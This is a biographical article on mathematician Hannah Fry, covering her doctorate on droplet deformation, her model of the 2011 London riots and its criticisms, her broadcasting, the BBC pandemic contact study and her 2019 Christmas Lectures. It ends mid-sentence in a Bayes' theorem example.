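# Hannah Fry: her career as mathematician, broadcaster and interviewer on artificial intelligence

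## Her career in outline and her doctorate on liquid droplets

Hannah Fry (born 21 February 1984) is a British mathematician, author and broadcaster, and the first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics at the University of Cambridge. She trained in fluid dynamics, the study of how liquids and gases move, and then spent more than a decade at University College London (UCL) applying mathematics to how people behave in cities. She has presented many science programmes for the BBC and, since 2019, the podcast of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

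Both her degrees are from UCL. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Hannah Fry* she says her first degree was in mathematics, while Live Forever Club's *Hannah Fry*, a short online profile, gives mathematics and theoretical physics. She received her PhD in 2011. She was a research associate in UCL's Department of Mathematics from 2010 to 2012, according to UCL's *2011 London riots*, a case study written for a national assessment of research. In October 2012 she became a lecturer at UCL's Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis, which studies cities with data and models. Live Forever Club listed her as an associate professor in May 2020. By 2021, when she was the guest in BBC Radio 4's *Hannah Fry on the power and perils of big data*, she was Professor of the Mathematics of Cities. She announced her move to Cambridge on 21 November 2024, the University of Cambridge reported the next day, and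 she took up the chair there on 1 January 2025.

### How she came to mathematics

Fry traces her start to one summer holiday when she was ten or eleven. In Numberphile's *Delicious Problems* (2018), a podcast interview, she said that her mother bought a mathematics textbook and made her work through a page a day before she could have any fun. When term began, Fry had already covered whatever the class was doing, and being ahead let her play with the subject. Her mother stayed strict, and BBC Radio 4 mentions a severe telling-off over a C for effort in mathematics when Fry was top of the class.

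Fry has given slightly different accounts of when she settled on mathematics. In Gotopia's *A Fireside Chat with Hannah Fry, Simon Singh & Kevlin Henney* she told Singh, a science writer, that his book *Fermat's Last Theorem* had made her decide to be a mathematician when she was about fifteen. On Radio 4 she said that she had not known she wanted to be one until she was one. Perhaps the book led her to choose mathematics as a subject but not yet as a career, because she did consider other careers. At sixteen she wanted to be a hairdresser. Her mother put off the argument until after Fry's A levels (mathematics, physics and chemistry), and then until after a degree.

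Fry's lasting ambition was to work in Formula One. Her father had raced motorbikes professionally, and she told Numberphile that she had wanted above all to work in motor racing. Nobody at her all-girls school talked about engineering as a career, so she pursued that goal through mathematics. According to The Week's *The teacher you wished you’d had*, she took the PhD to get into Formula One, but Fry says she chose topics she enjoyed and gradually moved towards racing.

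Fry estimated that women made up between a quarter and a third of the undergraduates on her course. Three of the forty or so PhD students were women, herself included. She said she never much minded, but she knew someone a couple of years ahead who dropped out because she felt so uncomfortable as the only woman in the room.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

Fry's doctorate starts from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of liquids and gases. They apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. The unknowns are the fluid's velocity and its pressure, at every point in space and every moment in time. For a fluid of constant density they read:

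ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density and μ the viscosity, or internal friction, which is high in honey and low in water. The left side of the first line is mass times acceleration for a small parcel of fluid. The right side is the sum of the push from high pressure towards low and the drag of the neighbouring fluid. The second line means that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. Fry chose these as her favourite equations at the Gotopia event because two lines on a sheet of A4 describe everything from a drop of dew moving on a leaf to the formation of a galaxy.

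Most of the difficulty lies in the term u·∇u, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. Because of this term, adding two solutions does not give a third, so the usual method of building a complicated solution from simple ones fails. In turbulent flow, speed and direction can differ greatly between points very close together. Exact formulas exist only for simplified problems of little or no physical interest, according to Plus' *Maths in a minute* (2015), and in practice people use computer approximations.

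A deeper question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a $1 million prize for the answer. The question was still open when Fry explained it to the Gotopia audience. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an AI system and checked by computer, that such a flow does not always stay smooth. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (Freiberger, 2026), published the next day, quoted Fry as saying that she was taking a moment to "mourn the equations".

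Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the result has no immediate practical consequences, because the equations treat fluids as perfectly continuous, while real fluids consist of molecules. The result also does not undermine Fry's thesis, since the proof concerns three-dimensional flow and her model was two-dimensional.

### Why a heavy droplet makes the problem easier

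The Navier–Stokes equations are hard to solve, and a droplet in a stream of air makes them harder. Each fluid has its own version of the equations, and the changing shape of the boundary between them must be found as part of the solution. Frank T. Smith, a fluid dynamicist and Fellow of the Royal Society, supervised Fry's work on this problem. *A study of droplet deformation* (Fry, 2011) considers only droplets much denser than the surrounding fluid. The ratio of the surrounding fluid's density to the droplet's is then small, which allowed Fry to simplify the equations.

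Water, for example, is about 800 times as dense as air, so the ratio of air's density to water's is about 1/800, or 0.00125. When air blows past a water droplet, the two fluids push on each other with equal and opposite forces where they meet. But a parcel of water has 800 times the mass of the same volume of air, so the same push gives it 1/800 of the acceleration. If the air blows at 8 metres per second, the water picks up a speed of only about 8/800 metres per second, or one centimetre per second, in the time the air takes to cross the droplet.

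At the boundary the two fluids must also move together, so the air touching the droplet is almost at rest, as it would be against a solid wall. To a first approximation, then, the air flows as it would over a solid bump of the same shape. Mathematicians call this approximation the leading order. They write the solution as a main part, plus a correction multiplied by the small number, plus a further correction multiplied by its square (here about 1/640,000). They solve for the main part first.

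The approximation holds only for a limited time because the effects of small pushes add up. Under a steady, unopposed push, the water moves a distance comparable to the droplet's length after roughly √800, or 28, crossing times. For a droplet two millimetres long in that 8-metre-per-second wind, this is about seven thousandths of a second. Fry therefore treated the droplet as solid only at each time step, and only over a certain span of time. Each step can calculate the airflow over the fixed shape, then the forces the air exerts on the surface, then the slow motion those forces cause inside the droplet. The surface moves a little, and the calculation repeats with the new shape.

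### The droplets she modelled

The first part of the thesis covers a droplet that starts as a semicircle stuck to a wall, along with some simpler test problems. The flow has a low to medium Reynolds number, which measures how far a fluid's momentum outweighs its internal friction. Fry computed how the flow changes over time in the surrounding fluid and inside the droplet, and coupled the two to find how the droplet deforms. She found that the motion inside the droplet passes through two stages, and worked out what this means for the velocities much later on.

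In the second part the Reynolds number is high, so friction matters mainly in a thin boundary layer where the wall slows the passing fluid. Fry's droplet lies entirely within that layer. She used a standard theory, the triple deck, which divides the flow near a small obstacle into three layers. Friction matters in the lowest, the viscous sublayer. The middle layer is the rest of the boundary layer, and the obstacle mostly just lifts it. The top layer lies outside the boundary layer, and there the lifted flow changes the pressure, which in turn affects the sublayer. On a surface one metre long, at a Reynolds number of a million, the textbook formulas give a boundary layer about a millimetre thick, a sublayer about a fifth of a millimetre thick, and a disturbed region about six millimetres long.

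Fry first analysed the surface of the droplet in this setting with a lubrication approximation. It assumes that the film is much longer than it is high, so the liquid moves almost parallel to the wall and the pressure hardly varies from bottom to top. This assumption rules out steep shapes. In the last part of the thesis she dropped it and found a full solution for the air over an obstacle of any shape. She then built a model in which the air deforms the droplet, which in turn redirects the air. The model can follow the surface even when the droplet is severely distorted, and of her results it goes furthest beyond the small, gentle changes that approximations are usually limited to.

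At the Gotopia event she said more drily that after four years she had a two-dimensional model that left out gravity and surface tension. Leaving out gravity matters little at this size, since the weight of the water adds only about 10 pascals of pressure in a droplet one millimetre high. Leaving out surface tension, the pull that keeps small drops round, matters more. In a water droplet with a radius of one millimetre, surface tension produces a pressure of about 140 pascals, while a wind of 8 metres per second exerts about 40. At 80 metres per second, closer to the take-off speed of an airliner, the wind exerts nearly 4,000 pascals. The model should therefore be more realistic in fast air than in a breeze, although air deep inside a boundary layer moves more slowly than the air above it.

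Fry names two uses for this kind of knowledge. One is clearing droplets from the surfaces of aircraft. The other is treating some aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels, by injecting glue into the bloodstream to create a droplet. Her models fit the aircraft example much better because their main simplification depends on a density ratio near 1/800. Blood is about as dense as water, and liquid glue is at most slightly denser than blood, so the simplification doesn't apply. The glue example is a reason to study droplets in general, but it would need a different model.

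### Motorsport and the return to UCL

After her doctorate, Fry got the job she had been aiming for, at an aerodynamics consultancy that designed wings for racing cars. She told Numberphile that these included Ferrari, Lotus and HRT cars. She had expected people to stand around a chalkboard, writing equations and arguing about the physics. Instead, she set up computer runs in the evening and picked the picture with the least blue in it the next morning. She compared this to throwing darts until one hits.

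The software did the mathematics. Plus' *Maths in a Minute* (2021) describes how such programs work. They divide the space around a car into a mesh of small elements, find a simplified solution in each one, and adjust neighbouring elements until they fit together. The mesh for one supersonic car had 100,000 million elements. This method gives engineers the air pressure all round the car without an exact formula. Fry had spent four years on the part of the work that the software now did. She found the rest boring and left after a couple of months.

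Sources differ on when Fry spent these months in motorsport. UCL lists her as a research associate from 2010, a year before the date on her thesis. Yet re:publica's *#rp14 speaker*, a conference biography from 2014, places the motorsport job between her PhD and her teaching at UCL, and Live Forever Club places it between the PhD and the research post. Fry gave Numberphile the same order, with a reason for each step, so it seems reliable. The dates can still fit, because a thesis usually carries the year of the degree, which may come months after the research ends. Fry was teaching undergraduates at twenty-two, in 2006 or early 2007, and if she began her four years of doctoral work around then, she finished around 2010. HRT also entered Formula One only in 2010. Most likely she finished her research that year, tried motorsport, started the UCL post before the end of the year and received her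 doctorate in 2011, though no source dates the racing job itself.

Fry sometimes gives a shorter version of this history herself. In *Hannah Fry will join us in Cambridge!* (Freiberger, 2024), she goes straight from her PhD to CASA, leaving out the two years in the Department of Mathematics.

Smith had helped to arrange the racing job because he knew how much she wanted it, and when he heard that she was unhappy there, he found her the research post. He had begun to study human behaviour, in what was then a very new overlap between mathematics and the social sciences. A moving crowd has something in common with a moving fluid, and differential equations can describe both, so the change of subject was smaller than it sounds. Within about a year of her return, the riots of August 2011 gave her a case to study.

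## Modelling the 2011 London riots and the mathematics of cities

The "mathematics of cities" treats a city as a system in which many people's separate choices form patterns. At UCL's Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis (CASA), Fry worked with physicists, computer scientists, architects, geographers and other mathematicians. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Hannah Fry HonFREng* lists her subjects as shopping, transport, urban crime, riots and terrorism, and says she advised governments, police forces and supermarkets.

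Fry explains why such work is possible in re:publica's *I predict a riot!* (2014), a recording of a talk she gave in Berlin. She had asked people on Twitter to guess how many sweets were in a jar that held 117. The guesses ranged from about 50 to 350 and averaged 117.9. Nobody could have predicted one person's guess, but the errors cancelled out. Errors cancel like this only if people guess independently. People in a city watch and follow one another, so a model of a city has to include how they influence each other.

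Fry's work on terrorism deals with this kind of influence over time. She introduces it in the 2016 Numberphile video *The Mathematics of Crime and Terrorism*. According to Day (2021), in *The mathematics of crime and terrorism*, she begins with independent random events, such as soldiers dying from horse kicks, where one death does not make the next more likely. Bombings are not independent in this way, so *Spatio-temporal patterns of IED usage by the Provisional Irish Republican Army* (2016), by Stephen Tench, Fry and Paul Gill, uses a Hawkes process, in which each attack raises the expected rate of further attacks for a while before the effect fades. The model fitted the bombings in Northern Ireland well, and the researchers also found that violence increased after operations by the British security forces. *A dynamic spatial model of conflict escalation* (2016), by Peter Baudains, Fry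 and colleagues, adds geography to an older model of arms races, so that the threat between two opponents depends on where they are.

### What the arrest records showed

The riots began in Tottenham, north London, on 6 August 2011, when a protest over the police shooting of Mark Duggan turned violent. They spread across London and to other English cities, and five people died. Fry was studying shopping habits at the time, and she noticed two maps in the Guardian showing where suspects had offended and where they lived. In Manchester the offences were in the city centre and the suspects' homes were in a ring around it, while in London both were scattered among many local centres. Fry told the Berlin audience that maps of shops and shoppers would have looked much the same.

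The Metropolitan Police gave the UCL team records of more than 4,000 arrests, most of which included the suspect's home address and the place of the offence. Rioting rose each evening and fell overnight. This pattern reminded Fry of flu returning each winter and suggested that the idea of rioting was contagious. The number of suspects from an area rose almost linearly with its deprivation. Eighty per cent of suspects had travelled less than three kilometres, and journeys became rarer with distance in much the same way as shopping trips do.

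### How the model works

*A mathematical model of the London riots and their policing* (2013), by Toby Davies, Fry, Alan Wilson and Steven Bishop, turns these patterns into equations. UCL credits Fry and Bishop with building the model, although Davies, from UCL's crime science department, is the first author.

Every resident in the model is inactive, rioting or under arrest. Epidemiologists divide a population in the same way, into susceptible, infected and removed. What moves people from the first group to the second is how attractive the possible targets look. Cartes and Davies (2021), in *Public disorder and transport networks in the Latin American Context*, restate the formula for the attractiveness of shopping centre j to someone who lives in area i:

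Wᵢⱼ = Zⱼ^α × exp(−β dᵢⱼ) × exp(−⌊γ Pⱼ/Rⱼ⌋)

Z is the amount of retail activity at the centre, d is its distance from home, and P and R are the numbers of police and rioters there. The half-brackets mean "round down to a whole number". The first factor represents the reward, the second the effort of travel and the third the risk of arrest. The modellers chose the constants α, β and γ to suit the data. With their α of 0.6, a centre with three times the retail activity is only about 1.9 times as attractive. With their γ of 0.11, the police start to put people off when they outnumber the rioters by about nine to one, and the centre's attractiveness then drops to 37% of what it was. Fry warned in Berlin that one person in the model does not correspond exactly to one real person, so the nine-to-one ratio should not be taken literally.

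The chance that a resident of area i decides to riot is

qᵢ = ρᵢ^μ × Wᵢ/(1 + Wᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the attractiveness of all the centres added together, ρᵢ measures the area's deprivation, and μ sets how strongly deprivation counts. In each unit of time, 0.006 × qᵢ of the inactive residents join in. If an area has 10,000 inactive residents and qᵢ is a half, 30 of them join. The contagion works through safety in numbers. As a crowd grows, there are fewer police for each rioter, the centre looks less risky, and more people come, until no deterrent effect is left.

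The next stage sends the rioters to their targets. If area i has Aᵢ active rioters, the number who go to centre j is

Tᵢⱼ = Aᵢ × Wᵢⱼ / Σₖ Wᵢₖ

so each centre gets a share in proportion to its attractiveness. Geographers use the same kind of formula to estimate where shoppers spend their money. It rests on a principle called entropy maximisation: of all the ways to distribute the trips that fit the known totals, take the pattern that the largest number of individual arrangements would produce. The model uses an average of recent attractiveness here, because news and travel take time.

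An example with invented numbers shows what this formula implies for policing. Suppose a centre's pull is its size times exp(−0.3 × distance in km). A centre of size 10 at 2 km has a pull of 5.5, and one of size 30 at 6 km has a pull of 5.0, so they draw 53% and 47% of the rioters. If police halve the pull of the nearer centre, the shares become 36% and 64%. The total pull, Wᵢ, falls from 10.4 to 7.7, but this lowers Wᵢ/(1 + Wᵢ) in the formula for joining only from 91% to 89%. In this example, the police mostly move the riot to the other centre and prevent very little of it.

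The police move too. Each centre has a demand for officers, Dⱼ, and receives a share of a fixed total in proportion to it:

Dⱼ = Zⱼ^α′ × exp(γ′ Rⱼ)

With the published γ′ of 0.012, every 58 extra rioters double a centre's demand. Distance does not appear in this formula, so officers can cross London at no cost, although they respond after a delay. The number of arrests among residents of area i is then

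Cᵢ = τ × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × (1 − exp(−⌊Pⱼ/Rⱼ⌋))

If rioters outnumber the police at a centre, the ratio of police to rioters rounds down to zero and the police arrest nobody. With one officer per rioter, the last bracket jumps to 0.63, and with τ at 0.75 the police arrest rioters at a rate of about 47% per unit of time. Cartes and Davies point out that the police at any one place therefore either regain control or lose it until reinforcements come.

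UCL describes the contest between police and rioters as Lotka–Volterra dynamics, after the standard equations for prey x and predators y:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

In the predator-prey model, prey breed at rate a and die when they meet predators, while predators multiply by eating prey and die at rate d. The likeness to rioters and police is fairly loose. Rioters attract police and police remove rioters, but the total number of officers stays fixed.

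### How well it fits, and what it implies for the police

To test the model, the team treated all five days of arrests as a single event and compared it with a simulation. The simulated severity matched the real severity in 26 of 32 London boroughs, by a lenient standard that also counted neighbouring severity categories as matches.

The team also used the model to examine why some places suffered so much more than others nearby. They simulated a very small riot in Brixton and another in a neighbouring shopping centre, and repeated this with each of four neighbours. Every time, the Brixton riot grew rapidly and the other died away. The results were nearly always the same for the other three worst-hit centres, Croydon, Clapham Junction and Ealing, with West Ealing as a partial exception. I find this more impressive than the borough figures, because the riots in Croydon and Ealing had surprised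 the police.

The police had put about 3,500 officers on the streets on the first night and 16,000 on the Tuesday, when they regained control. They wanted to know whether they had needed so many. Fry said in Berlin that a smaller number might have been enough, but that this should be taken "with a huge bucket load of salt". Because of rounding in the model's arrest formula, arrests stop if a crowd outgrows the police before reinforcements arrive, and the crowd keeps growing. In their later version of the model, Cartes and Davies found that police regained control when they outnumbered rioters by roughly two to one, and that riots were shorter when officers deployed quickly.

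UCL's publicity went further. Its 2013 press release, *City layout key to predicting riots*, opens by saying that police "will be able to predict the spread of riots". In the same release, Davies says more cautiously that the team took the start of the riots as given and studied how they developed. Fry told her Berlin audience that the work could not show when or where a riot would begin.

### Objections to the model

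Berestycki, Nadal and Rodríguez (2015) write in *A model of riots dynamics* that the London modellers tuned parameters to obtain a simulated burst of rioting qualitatively similar to the real one. Such tuning is normal, but it makes a good match with the 2011 riots weak evidence about future riots. This is less of a problem for the Brixton experiment, provided that the team did not choose the constants to favour Brixton.

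A harder problem is that the arrest records may over-represent people the police already knew. Ball and Drury (2012) explain in *Representing the Riots* that CCTV images help the police most when they have a named photograph for comparison, so people with uncovered faces and a police record were the easiest to identify. Nationally, the police made almost three quarters of the first three months' arrests within ten days of the riots, when they had studied only a small part of the footage. Tim Godwin, then acting head of the Metropolitan Police, told MPs that "the ones that you know are going to be arrested first".

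This bias affects the model's link between deprivation and rioting more than its data on where offences took place. If the police already knew more people in poor areas, that link would look stronger than it was. For *Reclaiming the everyday*, Tiratelli (2017) learned from senior officers that they had concentrated on crimes likely to end in conviction. This distorts the record of what people did, but he saw no reason why it should distort the record of where they did it. *Anarchy in the UK*, by Kawalerowicz and Biggs, maps the homes of 1,620 rioters across 25,022 small neighbourhoods and also connects rioting with deprivation. But it too relies on people whom the police had arrested and charged, so it cannot rule out the same bias.

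Researchers also disagree about why people rioted. In the model, rioters weigh goods against distance and risk. Tiratelli argues that such "criminal opportunism" cannot account for where the riots happened, and that people were partly claiming the public spaces in which they lived. In *London's 2011 riots*, the social psychologists Reicher, Stott and Drury blame deprivation and poor policing. The shopping formula suits most of the later riots much better than the first disorders in Tottenham and Hackney. According to Ball and Drury, crowds in those first disorders mainly attacked the police, while the main aim in most of the later ones was to take goods.

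In the model, police only deter rioters and make arrests, so extra officers can never make a simulated riot worse. If heavy policing angers a crowd, the model will overestimate what extra officers achieve. Fry's own work on Northern Ireland, where violence rose after security operations, suggests that this omission is serious.

### What later modellers changed

Berestycki and colleagues added anger, which the London model lacks, as a level of "social tension" that lets the same incident set off a riot in one place and pass almost unnoticed in another. *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots* (Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues, 2017) treats rioting only as an epidemic, which spreads because people hear of events elsewhere, with nearer events counting for more. French rioters stayed in their own neighbourhoods, so the travel to shops seen in London in 2011 is not a feature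 of riots in general. The French model therefore needs no choice of target, and it has no explicit police. With fewer than ten adjustable parameters and one social measure, the number of young men who had left school without a diploma, it closely followed three weeks of rioting across France.

Cartes and Davies kept the London equations and added public transport, which shortens the effective distance between stations. They simulated a simplified Latin American city of 1.2 million people. With public transport, rioting in the most deprived districts peaked at no more than a fifth of the level without it and lasted an eighth as long. Rioters gathered quickly in the centre, which drew in a large police force early, and those officers then moved on to the other districts. The result assumes that police can increase their numbers quickly and move anywhere without delay. Cartes and Davies say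 that without those two assumptions, transport makes the disorder larger.

### The film, the riot table and the TEDx talk

The link with deprivation made Fry want to know more about the people in the data. She met youth workers in Brixton, former gang members in Croydon, a young people's charity in Southwark, and teachers in Enfield who worked with pupils outside mainstream schools. In May 2012 she pitched a film about young people in deprived areas at a UCL event where researchers competed for the audience's votes. The 58 people there gave her the £1,000 prize, and the film, *Can Maths Predict a Riot?*, came out in January 2013. It also covered the lack of money for youth services, which had come up repeatedly in her conversations.

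Fry also worked with UCL computer scientists to make the "riot table", a game based on the model. Riots break out on a map of London projected onto a table, and the player tries to contain them by placing Lego police cars, which an Xbox Kinect sensor detects. People played it 226 times in 2012. Fry called it quite silly but hoped police could use a serious version to try out their own strategies.

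In June 2012, Fry spoke at the first TEDxUCL event. In the talk, *Is life really that complex?* (Fry, 2012), she compares social behaviour with leopards' spots and with predators and prey. About 100 people heard it in the room, and it had over 500,000 views by the end of July 2013, compared with about 5,600 for the film.

UCL used these figures in its case study to show that the research had benefited the public. They are good evidence that people paid attention, but the evidence that anyone changed their mind is much thinner, mainly a few appreciative comments. For example, Pauline Pearce, a Hackney resident who had confronted looters during the riots, told Fry, "You have really opened my eyes".

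### The Berlin talk

On 8 May 2014 Fry presented the model at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The organisers had advertised the research as an aid to future police deployments, and most of the questions were about that.

The first questioner asked what would happen if the word "rioting" were replaced with "demonstration", and whether such technology could have prevented the French Revolution. Fry answered that the model applied only to London in 2011, where people had no shared political aim and the police could easily deter them. She said it was much easier to put someone off stealing trainers than to stop someone fighting for freedom. Her answer fairly described what her equations can do, but left open what other people might do with the same methods. In *Understanding street protests*, Petrovskii, Shishlenin and Glukhov (2025) have since modelled a political movement,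 France's Yellow Vests, and they present their results as a step towards more efficient "protests management". In their model, a change of 10–20% in police presence can more than double or halve a protest's size or length.

Another audience member said that police arrest underprivileged people more often, so a model based on arrests would send officers back to the same areas and reinforce the bias. Fry agreed that the data had flaws, but said the team had used only large-scale patterns from the records to shape the model's assumptions. She then admitted that she had forgotten the second part of the question, so she never answered the point about reinforcement. Relying on large-scale patterns helps with individual errors in the data, but a consistent bias against poor areas would itself be a large-scale pattern.

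A sociologist who had watched the riots described Turkish shop owners in east London who banded together and drove looters away, while larger crowds elsewhere waited for the police. The model does not include bystanders. Fry suggested that British newspapers made people afraid to intervene by giving so much coverage to people who were hurt doing so.

Fry later called the session "a bloodbath" in DataRobot's *Dr. Hannah Fry on the Value of Mind-Blowing Mathematical Insights* (2020) and said people had heckled her. In the recording of the session, however, the questions are critical but mostly polite, one speaker thanks her for an insightful talk, and the audience applauds. The microphones may have missed some of the heckling, though one interruption is noticeable because Fry stops to concede "fair point".

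She says her mistake was ignoring what police control means in a city with Berlin's history. Back in London she noticed colleagues overlooking similar ethical problems, and the experience led to her book *Hello World*. According to Global Player's summary of *Hannah Fry on the power and perils of big data*, she now asks what the numbers represent, how else people could use an algorithm, and whether society wants it. *Contagion* (2021), a blog post that compares her talks, quotes her telling a Royal Institution audience in 2018 that nobody can judge algorithms "good or bad in isolation", without considering how people will use them.

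## Broadcasting, prizes and the Cambridge professorship

Fry first reached a large audience with her 2012 TEDxUCL talk, but a talk about dating made her famous. "The Mathematics of Love" went viral in 2015 and has had well over six million views, according to Jackson (2026) in *2026 Leelavati Prize*, a profile for the International Mathematical Union. Fry turned the talk into a book of the same name, which sold well and was published in a dozen languages. She calls herself an "accidental broadcaster" because she started giving talks only to explain her team's research on cities.

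### From dating to The Rest Is Science

One result in the book is the 37% rule. It assumes that you will meet a known number of possible partners, one at a time and in random order, and can never go back to anyone you have turned down. You have the best chance of ending up with the best partner if you turn down the first 37%, then accept the first person who is better than everyone before them.

The 37% comes from a short calculation. Let x be the fraction you turn down at the start, and suppose the best partner arrives at point t, also measured as a fraction of the whole sequence. If t is later than x, you will still be single at that point only if the best of all the earlier people was in the group you turned down at the start. The chance of that is x/t. The best partner is equally likely to arrive at any point, so the overall chance of success is

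P(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (x/t) dt = −x ln x

The chance of success is largest when x is 1/e, or about 0.37, and is then also about 37%. The rule is a good introduction to the mathematics of when to stop searching, but it is rather poor dating advice. If the best partner is in the first 37%, nobody later will be good enough and you end up alone. Choosing the second-best partner also counts as a complete failure.

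The example is typical of Fry, who starts with something people already care about and brings in the mathematics when they need it. In the Plus interview *The Leelavati Prize 2026* (2026), she says that she almost never uses the word "maths", because many people had such a bad time with it at school. She tries instead to create "a hole in people's imagination", so that they want exactly the piece of information that comes next.

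In each episode of *Curious Cases*, on BBC Radio 4 since February 2016, Fry and a co-presenter try to answer a listener's question. Her co-presenter was first the geneticist Adam Rutherford, with whom she also wrote a book, and since 2024 has been the comedian Dara Ó Briain. In *The Secret Genius of Modern Life*, on BBC Two from 2022, she explains how familiar things such as bank cards and passports work. In her Radio 4 series *Uncharted*, she tells stories about graphs.

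On 25 November 2025, Fry began presenting the podcast *The Rest Is Science* with Michael Stevens, creator of the YouTube channel Vsauce. Each week, one episode explores a single topic and another starts from a curious object. The questions discussed in the first episode included whether water is wet. Reviews were mixed. The Week reports that The Telegraph found the opening episode "a delight", but Patricia Nicol of The Times compared the launch episodes to nervous first-year students showing off to each other. In a chat between two enthusiasts, the presenters can enjoy a fact before the audience has any reason to be interested in it, a weakness that Fry's other formats avoid.

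Her next book, *No One Knows What They're Doing*, is about the value of doubt and is due in September 2027.

### The BBC pandemic experiment

*Contagion! The BBC Four Pandemic*, broadcast on 22 March 2018, marked the centenary of the 1918 flu. Fry presented it with Javid Abdelmoneim, a doctor who had treated Ebola patients. To predict an epidemic, modellers need to know how far people travel and whom they meet. But the standard survey of contacts, from 2005–06, covered only 1,012 people in Great Britain. The BBC worked with the University of Cambridge and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine on a phone app to collect better data. Fry set out to recruit 10,000 volunteers, and nearly 30,000 had taken part by the broadcast, according to the BBC (2018).

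The app served two studies. In Haslemere, a town in Surrey, it tracked 469 volunteers for three days in October 2017 (Kissler 2018, *BBC Pandemic, Haslemere Edition*). The researchers could work out how close each pair of volunteers came to each other. In the national study, the app recorded each person's location hourly for 24 hours, to the nearest square kilometre. Volunteers then listed the people they had met, with each person's estimated age, where they met, and whether they touched or only talked.

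*Contagion! The BBC Four Pandemic*, by Klepac, Kissler and Gog, describes the simulation they built with data from the first 28,947 national volunteers. They divided the UK into 9,370 areas. At the start of an outbreak, each infected person passes the flu to 1.8 others on average, mostly two or three days after catching it. The chance that the flu reaches another area falls with distance, in line with the volunteers' journeys. The 336 most crowded areas have a small extra link, so the flu can jump to cities such as Belfast and Glasgow. The simulated flu started in Haslemere, as the programme's story required, and reached most of the country in about seven weeks.

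The modellers put the deaths at 863,000, while the BBC's press release gave 886,000. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because both sources use a 2% death rate among those infected, and 2% of the release's 43 million infections is 860,000. Both figures are very pessimistic because they are based on everyone who catches the virus falling ill. In the official planning scenario that the BBC cited, only about 60% of infected people fall ill, which would bring the toll closer to 520,000.

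The team also simulated what would happen if everyone washed their hands five to ten extra times a day. They estimated that this would reduce transmission by 22% and deaths by 260,000, or 30%. The saving in deaths is larger than the cut in transmission because every infection avoided also prevents later ones. A textbook formula gives nearly the same result. If each case at first infects R₀ others, the fraction z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

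z = 1 − exp(−R₀z)

Lowering R₀ by 22%, from 1.8 to 1.41, reduces z by 29%, from 73% to 52%. The modellers admitted that it was optimistic to expect everyone to comply. They had also done most of the work in three weeks and ran each scenario only once for the programme, so viewers saw one possible outcome of each scenario rather than a range.

### What the data did for Covid research

The app stayed open until December 2018, by which time more than 86,000 people had started the survey and 40,177 had completed it. Fry was one of the researchers who published the contact data in March 2020, as Covid was spreading in Britain. *Contacts in context* (Klepac, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 36,155 participants, about 36 times as many as in the British part of the older survey. The researchers had dropped 4,007 others because the app's slider for a contact's age started at 50, so anyone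 who left it alone reported meeting a 50-year-old. The sample also had no children under 13 and too few people over 65, a serious gap for a disease that was most dangerous to the old.

In April 2020 the government published *Using BBC Pandemic data to model the impact of isolation* (Kucharski, Klepac and colleagues, 2020), which lists Fry in the project team. The model gives each simulated patient a set of contacts from the survey, then infects some of them at random. The risk is 15% for people in the same household and 6% for other contacts.

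Suppose someone with symptoms lives with three people, meets eight new people a day and is infectious for five days. If each household member has a 15% chance of being infected and each outside contact has a 6% chance, the expected number of infections is 3 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.06, or 2.85. The 40 outside contacts account for 2.4 of these, so quarantining the household does little by itself. Tracing everyone means finding 43 people for a single case, compared with an average of 47 in the paper.

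A later version appeared in The Lancet Infectious Diseases, with Fry as a co-author. London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *UK modelling study finds case isolation and contact tracing vital to COVID-19* (2020) gives an estimated reproduction number of 2.6 without controls. The estimate falls to 1.8 if people with symptoms isolate. It falls to 0.94, just low enough for the epidemic to shrink, if tracers also find all their contacts by hand. The model assumed that 90% of contacts would obey quarantine. At 5,000 new cases a day, 150,000 to 200,000 people would have to enter quarantine every day, which Fry said would be "a big challenge".

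Other researchers used the Haslemere data. By coincidence, the town had the first recorded case of someone catching Covid within the UK, in February 2020. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *BBC Contagion experiment offers insights into COVID-19 control strategies* reports that, in simulations on the volunteers' network, contact tracing made outbreaks smaller but sent many people into quarantine, and moderate social distancing reduced that number. The data are limited, though, covering only three days in one small town. *Using a real-world network to model the trade-off between stay-at-home restriction, vaccination* had to repeat those days to fill a fortnight.

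Jackson writes that the government used the studies in its response to Covid. The April paper was published, so officials probably read it, but that does not show which decisions it changed. The benefit to research is much clearer. Fry said in 2018 that a university working alone would have struggled to recruit so many people, and the small size of the earlier survey supports her.

### The 2019 Christmas Lectures

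The Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a series of science talks founded by Michael Faraday in 1825, are now televised. Jackson calls Fry the second mathematician to give them, after Christopher Zeeman in 1978, though by another count she was the fourth. Her series, *Secrets and Lies*, was about the hidden power of mathematics and drew more than two million viewers.

Fry opened by standing under a large bag of green gunk hanging from a string with a small weight attached. After a countdown the bag fell, the string wound itself round a stick, and the bag stopped almost in front of her face. She had calculated the weight beforehand. Each turn of the string multiplies the load that friction lets the weight hold. At a friction coefficient of 0.25, a weight can hold about 4.8 times its own pull after one turn and about 111 times after three. Fry admitted she was still a little worried, and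 called mathematics "a way to step outside ourselves and be objective".

Her favourite demonstration was about Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Assistants wheeled out 100 wrapped presents, and Fry told the children that five contained new phones and the rest held satsumas or socks. Her fellow presenter Matt Parker played the owner of a scanning machine that was 80% accurate. The machine was actually a box with a person hidden inside, throwing presents out.

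If "80% accurate" means that the machine is right about 80% of the phones and 80% of the other presents, it flags four of the five phones. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 95 presents, which is 19. Of the 23 presents it picks out, only four are phones:

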